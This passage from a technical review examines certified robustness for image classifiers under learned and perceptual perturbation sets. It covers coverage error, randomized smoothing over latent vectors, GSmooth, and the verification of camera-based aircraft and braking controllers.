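| ℓ∞ norm | 13 |

All four exclude the class change. The ℓ2 norm does surprisingly well, but the paper's main plots compare projected displacement only with ℓ∞ and DreamSim. One photograph and one class change are too little evidence to tell whether the ℓ2 norm or projected displacement is better. However, the projected-displacement set always contains the ℓ2 ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest stored picture.

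The set's failures on the lionfish include five of the most common corruptions. The last column gives the upper limit on the approximation error (mean squared error) as a share of the unchanged-input error.

| Corruption | Projected displacement | DreamSim | Limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.41 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Contrast | 1.54 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Fog | 1.87 | 0.49 | 22% |
| Frost | 2.31 | 0.44 | 32% |
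| Snow | 2.53 | 0.53 | 37% |

The value is high because brightening a picture moves it towards every pale photograph in the collection. Still, the set contains a version with 71% of the brightness change, and even for snow it removes at least 63% of the unchanged input's error. In the earlier example of a uniformly brighter picture, norm balls of the usual radii removed between 9% and 29% of the error.

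Muthukumar and colleagues treat the corruptions as harmless by definition, but they defend the high values for severe weather by arguing that it removes most of the signal. If a person can still recognise the lionfish in the snow, excluding that image is a failure of coverage. Only human judgements can establish whether the lionfish is still recognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that researchers have ways to measure human judgements as a perturbation grows, but have not applied them to large changes under which a model keeps its label. A robust classifier would be a poor substitute for human judges. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that models trained for robustness within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 can draw class boundaries very different from people's.

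### What the stored pictures miss

The class changes in the ImageNet experiment replace the whole picture. A small edit can also change the class, and projected displacement may fail to exclude it. For example, repainting a speed-limit sign from 30 to 80 might change 500 pixels by 0.8 in all three colours. The ℓ2 norm of this edit is 31, so no projection of it can exceed 31. The repainted sign is therefore inside the set unless a stored picture is within 62 of the original, a typical difference of only 0.16 per value. If the sign is inside the set, a classifier that is stable over the whole set must still classify it as 30.

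The set also depends on which pictures the researchers store. In the two-pixel example, adding C = (0.9, 0.5) raises the value for the brighter left pixel from 0.96 to 1.50 and removes that change from the set. Storing more pictures can only shrink the set, so it excludes more class changes and may reduce coverage. Muthukumar and colleagues found that they needed at least 20 pictures per class to give every class change in their training data a value above 1, and their computers could handle 50. Their selection starts from a random picture in each class, so a second run could produce a different set. Deciding which stored pictures count as unsafe also requires knowing the class of x.

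The set can easily include unnatural pictures. The 49,950 directions can constrain at most 49,950 of the 150,528 dimensions. In the remaining 100,578 or more, a change of any size has a projected displacement of zero, so only the pixel limits restrict it. The set is also convex, so if it contains a photograph and an elastically distorted version, it also contains their average, which looks like a double exposure. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't designed to detect pictures unlike the data.

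A test on published robust classifiers gives only limited evidence that a projected-displacement limit removes changes of class. The best classifier, ConvNeXt-L, had 25% accuracy under attack in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255, and 32% when the attack also had to stay within the limit. XCiT-L12 rose from 4% to 17%. Muthukumar and colleagues interpret these increases as a sign that the limit removes unsafe changes. But the limit in this test was also 16/255, or about 0.06, which is far stricter than the threshold of 1. At a threshold of 1, the limit would seldom matter, because changes in that ball have an ℓ2 norm of at most 24.3 and could reach the limit only if a stored picture were within 48.7 of the original. The test also ran the attack without the limit and projected the result afterwards, so an attack designed for the smaller set might lower the accuracies measured under the limit.

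### Sets based on perceptual distance

Another way to avoid a generator is to keep the ball but replace the norm with a learned distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines S(x) as all pictures within a fixed LPIPS distance of x. Testing coverage again requires only one function, d(x, x̃). The set is meant to contain changes that people can't see, so it excludes heavy fog by design.

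To check LPIPS distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people about 2,800 pairs of original and altered pictures, each picture for one second in turn, and asked whether the two were the same. The alterations came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Two of the attacks searched for harmful pictures within an LPIPS limit, so the agreement also covered changes chosen using the distance itself.

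They then trained classifiers on the worst pictures they could find in such sets. On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, the best classifier classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all five other attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, spatial and recolouring), none of which it had trained on, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. LPIPS gives similar distances to different kinds of change that are similarly visible, so one moderate limit can include them all, whereas a norm ball would have to be huge. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 89.1% with standard training to 72.6%. The set is also not convex, and projecting onto it takes an approximate search.

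The main objection is that an attacker can manipulate these distances. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes people don't notice often reverse which of two pictures a metric rates as more like a third. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness in DreamSim, which agreed with people on 96.2% of such comparisons before an attack. Changes to the reference picture with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 reduced this to 46.3%, and changes of 2.0 reduced it to 0.9%. In another attack, on 500 ImageNet pictures, changes of at most 1.0 raised the average DreamSim distance between a picture and its nearly identical copy from 0 to 0.6. A set based on DreamSim with a threshold of 0.25 would leave out those copies.

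Ordinary fog isn't designed to fool DreamSim, so DreamSim distance can still be a reasonable way to test whether the set covers fog. The weakness matters more when an attack or a training procedure searches the set for its worst member, because the search can exploit errors in the distance.

LipSim limits those errors by construction, because a change with an ℓ2 norm of s can alter its distance by at most s. It agreed with people on only 85.6% of comparisons without an attack, but still on 72.2% under the attack of size 2.0. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, avoided the loss on ordinary comparisons by further training CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, against small ℓ∞ attacks. For one version of CLIP, agreement with people rose from 85.1% to 91.1% on ordinary comparisons and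 from 0% to 71.8% under attack. On a second collection, of small picture patches with various distortions, agreement under attack was only 20.3%. Those distortions are closer to the blur and compression that a perturbation set has to cover.

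## What a certificate on a learned set proves

A coverage test can show that S(x) has a member close to x̃, and a certificate can show that a classifier makes the same prediction on every member of S(x). Together they don't prove anything about the classifier's prediction on x̃, because x̃ is usually close to the set but not in it. This matters more when the approximation error is larger.

### One network from latent vector to answer

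Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, certify classifiers on the outputs of CVAEs trained with Wong and Kolter's method. For a fixed picture x, the prior network's centre μ(x) and spread σ(x) are constants. The generator's output is a picture, which is what the classifier f takes as input, so the two networks can be joined into one:

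Q(u) = f(g(μ(x) + u·σ(x), x)).

This network takes a latent vector u and returns a score for each class. The verifier must prove that the correct class has the highest score for every u within the latent radius. The generators' latent vectors have only eight numbers, so the verifier works with eight inputs instead of the 784 pixel values of a digit.

The generator's last layer makes verification difficult because it computes each pixel value with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps the value between 0 and 1. A digit requires 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 photograph requires 3,072. A verifier can treat a ReLU unit exactly by considering its two straight pieces separately. It can't do this with a sigmoid, so it encloses the curve between two straight lines and allows any point between them. The proof may then fail because of a point that isn't on the curve. For example, the sigmoid of 0 is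 0.5, but the verifier might report a misclassification that could occur only if it were 0.6.

Wu and colleagues use such false counterexamples to improve the enclosure. They add a bound made of two line segments that meet on the sigmoid curve at the input in question. Here the segments meet at (0, 0.5), which rules out the output 0.6. They then run the verifier again. They add at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round, because refining every sigmoid at the start made the verifier slower and less successful.

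For sheared digits and one pair of networks, the average certified latent radius was 0.104 with straight lines alone, 0.139 with a search over cases, and 0.157 with refinement. For fog on CIFAR-10, the radii were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287. With a second fog generator and the same classifier, the radius with refinement was only 0.194, so a certified latent radius depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

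They also tried to certify the first 100 correctly classified test pictures for each kind of perturbation, with a limit of 20 minutes per picture. The table shows how many they certified.

| Perturbation | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
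| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The shear task in the 2024 competition for verification tools has the same form.

These radii are small. The method accepts only linear limits on the input, so the radius presumably limits each latent number separately. If all eight numbers matter, a random draw from the prior network's distribution falls within a radius of 0.5 about once in 2,200 draws. Shear has a single parameter, so a well-trained CVAE might use only one latent number for it. Even then, a radius of 0.1 would contain only about 8% of the shears, and a radius of 0.5 about 38%. The centre of the latent ball is probably a moderately sheared digit, not an upright one, so the 76 certificates at radius 0.1 would cover a narrow range of slants around the average.

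Sampling from the set can't replace the proof. In another experiment with sheared digits, two training methods gave similar accuracy on the generator's outputs, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at a latent radius of 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of digits for the first classifier and 73.8% for the second. A classifier trained on the generator's outputs reached 86.6%. Like the results of the earlier attacks, this is not evidence of coverage.

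### Whether Wu and colleagues measured coverage

Wu and colleagues report no approximation error. To show that the sets contain the intended perturbations, they offer sample pictures, taken at regular steps through the latent space, and Wong and Kolter's theorems about CVAEs. The samples show that the generator can produce plausible slants or fog, but not how close it comes to a particular x̃. The theorems bound that distance, but for Wong and Kolter's own sets the bound requires a much larger latent radius than the one used.

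Coverage would have been easy to measure. Despite the paper's title, a program made all the perturbed pictures, at strengths drawn at random from a chosen range. The same program could have made new pairs from the test pictures, and the encoder and PGD could then have estimated the error at each certified radius.

The paper acknowledges that a guarantee depends on the quality of its generator. It suggests inspecting the counterexamples from failed proofs to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This can reveal that a set contains too much, because an absurd picture can turn up as a counterexample, but it can't reveal that a set contains too little. If the set lacks some kind of fog, that fog never appears as a counterexample, and leaving it out can only make the proof easier.

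### From the set to the observed picture

Suppose a verifier has certified S(x), and the nearest member of S(x) to x̃ is x', at distance δ. The certificate establishes the classifier's answer on x', but that answer holds for x̃ only if it doesn't change between x' and x̃. Since x' may be unknown, a sufficient condition is that the answer stays the same within δ of every member of S(x).

This condition is necessary whenever the approximation error is above zero, however small it is. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, (0.5, 0.5), and the generator adds the same amount to both. A classifier outputs "A" if the pixels differ by less than 0.01 and "B" otherwise. Every member of the set has two equal pixels, so the certificate for "A" is valid. But a faint shadow that changes the picture to (0.5, 0.48) changes the output to "B", even though the mean squared error between the shadowed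 picture and (0.49, 0.49), a member of the set, is only 0.0001.

Learned sets are especially prone to this problem because they have far fewer dimensions than the pictures. A generator with eight latent numbers produces at most an eight-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values, and an observed picture will almost never lie exactly on it. Rounding the values of a CIFAR-10 photograph to the usual 256 levels moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.06. A norm ball has the same number of dimensions as the pictures, so a picture well inside it stays inside after rounding.

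For Wong and Kolter's corrupted photographs, the measured error of 0.005 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9, nearly eight times the usual radius of 0.5 for ℓ2 robustness on these pictures. If the reconstruction error of 0.00057 better reflects how close the set's nearest members are, the distance is about 1.3, still more than twice the usual radius.

These distances assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1, which the published results support. The common alternative, dividing the values by their standard deviation (roughly 0.25 for CIFAR-10), would multiply squared errors by about 16. A clean photograph would then be at least 0.3 from its corrupted version x̃ on average, but the furthest members that Wong and Kolter found average only 0.17. Even those members would be closer to x̃ than the clean photograph is, which is hard to believe of a set that covers twelve different corruptions.

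One remedy is to enlarge the set by δ before certifying it:

S_δ(x) = {g(z, x) + e : ‖z‖ ≤ ε, ‖e‖ ≤ δ}.

The enlarged set contains every picture within δ of the original set, so a certificate for it covers every x̃ that passes the coverage test. However, e has one number for every pixel value, so for the digits the verifier's inputs increase from eight to 792, which gives up most of the benefit of working with latent vectors. With δ = 3.9, the enlarged set would also contain an ℓ2 ball of that radius around each member of the original set, with all the disadvantages of large balls.

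The alternative is to require a margin in the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier's Lipschitz constant limits the change in the correct class's lead over any other class to L per unit of ℓ2 distance. The verifier then has to prove that this lead is greater than Lδ, rather than just greater than zero, on every member of S(x). With L = 2, an approximation error δ of 0.1 requires a lead of more than 0.2, and an error of 3.9 requires more than 7.8. This adds no inputs to the verification, but a classifier with a small enough L may be less accurate.

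### Voting over latent vectors

Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote. In its usual form, a program adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The vote changes slowly as the picture moves, so a large majority guarantees that the answer stays the same within a certain distance. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the certified ℓ2 radius is

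R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 84% gives a radius of about one σ.

Wong and Kolter add the noise to the latent vector instead. For each photograph, they draw 100 latent vectors to choose the answer and 10,000 more to certify it, with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 give the same answer, p is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. They therefore choose three noise levels so that the largest possible radii are 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the radii they use in their attacks. Results for the corrupted photographs are percentages.

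| Latent noise σ | Clean | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Certified at radius 2.7 | Certified at radius 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 | 39.4 |

At σ = 1.22, a certificate at radius 3.9 requires all 10,000 votes to agree. All the votes were for the correct answer on 15.3% of the photographs. No noise level certified any photograph at radius 10.2. Like the attacks at radius 3.9, the certificates cover most defocus blur and JPEG compression but not fog, frost or snow.

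One entry in the table looks like a copying error. At σ = 3.19, the share of photographs certified at radius 2.7 is 86.7%, exactly the accuracy on clean photographs. If the entry were right, every correctly classified photograph would have at least 80% of the votes, yet fewer than half of them could reach the 89% needed for radius 3.9.

The highest noise level also puts most of the noisy samples far outside the learned set. In 512 dimensions, noise with σ = 3.19 has a typical length of 3.19 × √512, or about 72, but the latent radius is 28. (Wong and Kolter give the length as about 23, which is correct for σ = 1.) Most of the votes are therefore on pictures that the decoder never learned to produce, which may explain the lower accuracy in the last row.

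The lighting experiment used σ = 6.90. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly on real photographs, compared with 41.7% for a network trained on the worst members of the learned set. The smoothed network certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35, which contains half of the validation encodings.

Even if the approximation error were zero, there would be another gap between these certificates and an observed picture x̃. The certification procedure gives the generator the original picture x and proves that the vote over the pictures g(shift + noise, x) stays the same for any shift of the latent vector by up to R. In use, the classifier receives only x̃, so if it runs the same vote, it classifies the pictures g(noise, x̃) instead.

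The two agree if applying the generator twice has the same effect as applying it once with the latent vectors added together. Brightness works this way, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. A generator that puts snow on clean photographs may not have this property when it starts from a snowy one, and CVAE training does not enforce it. The certificates of Wu and colleagues avoid this problem because they apply to the classifier's direct prediction on each generated picture.

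Smoothing the pixels as well would be an impractical way to cover the remaining distance of 3.9. With 10,000 votes in full agreement, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2 on every pixel value, while the whole range from black to white is 1.

### Carrying the error into the radius

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, deal with both gaps. They start from an image change with a known parameter θ, such as the strength of a blur, and train a surrogate network to imitate it. The surrogate has the form

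τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameter θ, F₂ encodes the picture, and H turns the sum of the two encodings into the changed picture. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over random values of θ, as usual, and also over noise added to the sum inside the surrogate. This second noise lets the proof cover changes such as zoom blur or pixelation, where applying the change twice is not equivalent to applying it once with a different parameter.

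The noise also limits the damage from an inaccurate surrogate. If the real blurred picture differs slightly from the imitation, F₂ encodes it slightly differently, and the vote changes little because it already includes noise at that point. Hao and colleagues prove that if the surrogate is always within an ℓ2 distance η of the real change, the certified radius for the real change is more than

R(1 − Aη),

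where R is the radius for the surrogate. The constant A depends on how quickly the surrogate's layers change, and not on the classifier. If A is 0.05 and η is 2, for example, the real change keeps at least 90% of the radius. If Aη reaches 1, nothing remains. With an error of 3.9, A would have to be below about a quarter for the theorem to give any radius at all.

Hao and colleagues report the share of pictures they could certify after this correction. Each change's radius is in the units of its own parameter, so the radii aren't comparable between rows.

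| Change | Certified radius | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |

None of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify these four changes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was slightly higher than certified accuracy, for example 25.5% compared with 25.0% for defocus blur. The certificates were therefore consistent with the attacks and close to the best possible. For rotation, which has a simple formula, a specialised method did better, certifying 70.6% on CIFAR-10 compared with 65.6%.

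The theorem includes the approximation error in its guarantee, but it needs the maximum error, not an average. Hao and colleagues describe the effect of the error as negligible in practice. To verify that for a particular surrogate, a tester would have to bound the error at every parameter value in the range, since a sample of values might miss the worst one. For a blur, the tester can at least compare the surrogate with the real change, because a program can produce that change at any strength. For changes of lighting in a room, the only real examples are the available photographs, so the tester would have to replace the maximum with a statistical bound on the error in new scenes.

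### Controllers that steer by camera

Engineers face the same problem when they verify a vehicle that steers by camera. They want to know whether any starting position could lead it off the road, but no formula describes every image its camera might record. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on its wing. The paper replaces the camera with a generator, which takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent numbers, and produces a picture that the camera might record.

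The analysis divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the range of steering angles over all the generated pictures, and a model of the aircraft's motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, the analysis guarantees that it stays there. From headings within 10 degrees of straight, it ends up near the centre within 16 seconds.

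Unlike Wu and colleagues, they measured coverage. Their "recall metric" is the approximation error under another name: the ℓ2 distance from each of the 10,000 training pictures to the closest picture that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. Because the generator is small and has only two latent numbers, they could use a verifier to solve for the minimum distance. A PGD search would give only an upper bound.

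Katz and colleagues used the metric to identify a bad generator. One version, trained as a GAN, had larger distances and produced mainly pictures of the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. The version they chose was trained to copy a bigger GAN, and its worst error was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. They also used the metric when they reduced the range of each latent number from ±1 to ±0.8 to remove pictures with strange artefacts. Coverage didn't get much worse, so the smaller set was a reasonable choice.

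But the guarantee doesn't use these distances and holds only for generated pictures. A Lipschitz bound could extend it to real ones. If the steering angle changes by at most L per unit of picture distance, and every real picture is within r of a generated one, one can widen each cell's steering range by Lr in both directions and repeat the analysis. Katz and colleagues suggest that later work combine the generator with noise, which would enlarge the set.

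A controller also needs the set to cover every picture in a journey. If 1% of real pictures have no close match in the set, and the misses are independent, 63% of journeys with 100 pictures include at least one miss. The proof does not apply to those journeys, although a single miss need not cause an accident, since the controller may correct the steering at the next picture.

Katz and colleagues had to simplify the pictures to make the analysis possible. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that they reduced colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16. A close match is easier to find only because most of the detail is gone. The controller they verified uses the small pictures, so the result is little evidence about one that uses the full image.

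The more recent *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a generator whose latent numbers are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. A certificate then covers a range of conditions that an engineer can compare with those on a real road. The proof lets these quantities change independently at every step, so it also covers light that flickers unrealistically.

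Akinwande and colleagues use a simpler test of the generator than the recall metric. The simulator records the position and lighting for each picture, so they can take a picture the generator didn't train on, give the generator the same values, and measure the distance between its output and that picture. If the picture's conditions are within the stated ranges, this distance is an upper bound on the approximation error. Computing it requires no encoder or search. They report that their generator matches such pictures more closely than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

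On an emergency-braking task with colour images, the method resolves over 80% of the starting states. A state counts as resolved if the method either proves it safe or finds a failure, so this figure is not the share of safe states. On the greyscale version of the task, with an existing GAN, the method resolves every state, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier left unresolved.

Both groups compared their generators with simulated pictures. Katz and colleagues used flight-simulator pictures of a single 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to later work. Low errors on these pictures show that the generator imitates the simulator well. Testing whether it covers what a camera on a real aircraft records would require photographs from that camera, with the aircraft's position and heading for each one.
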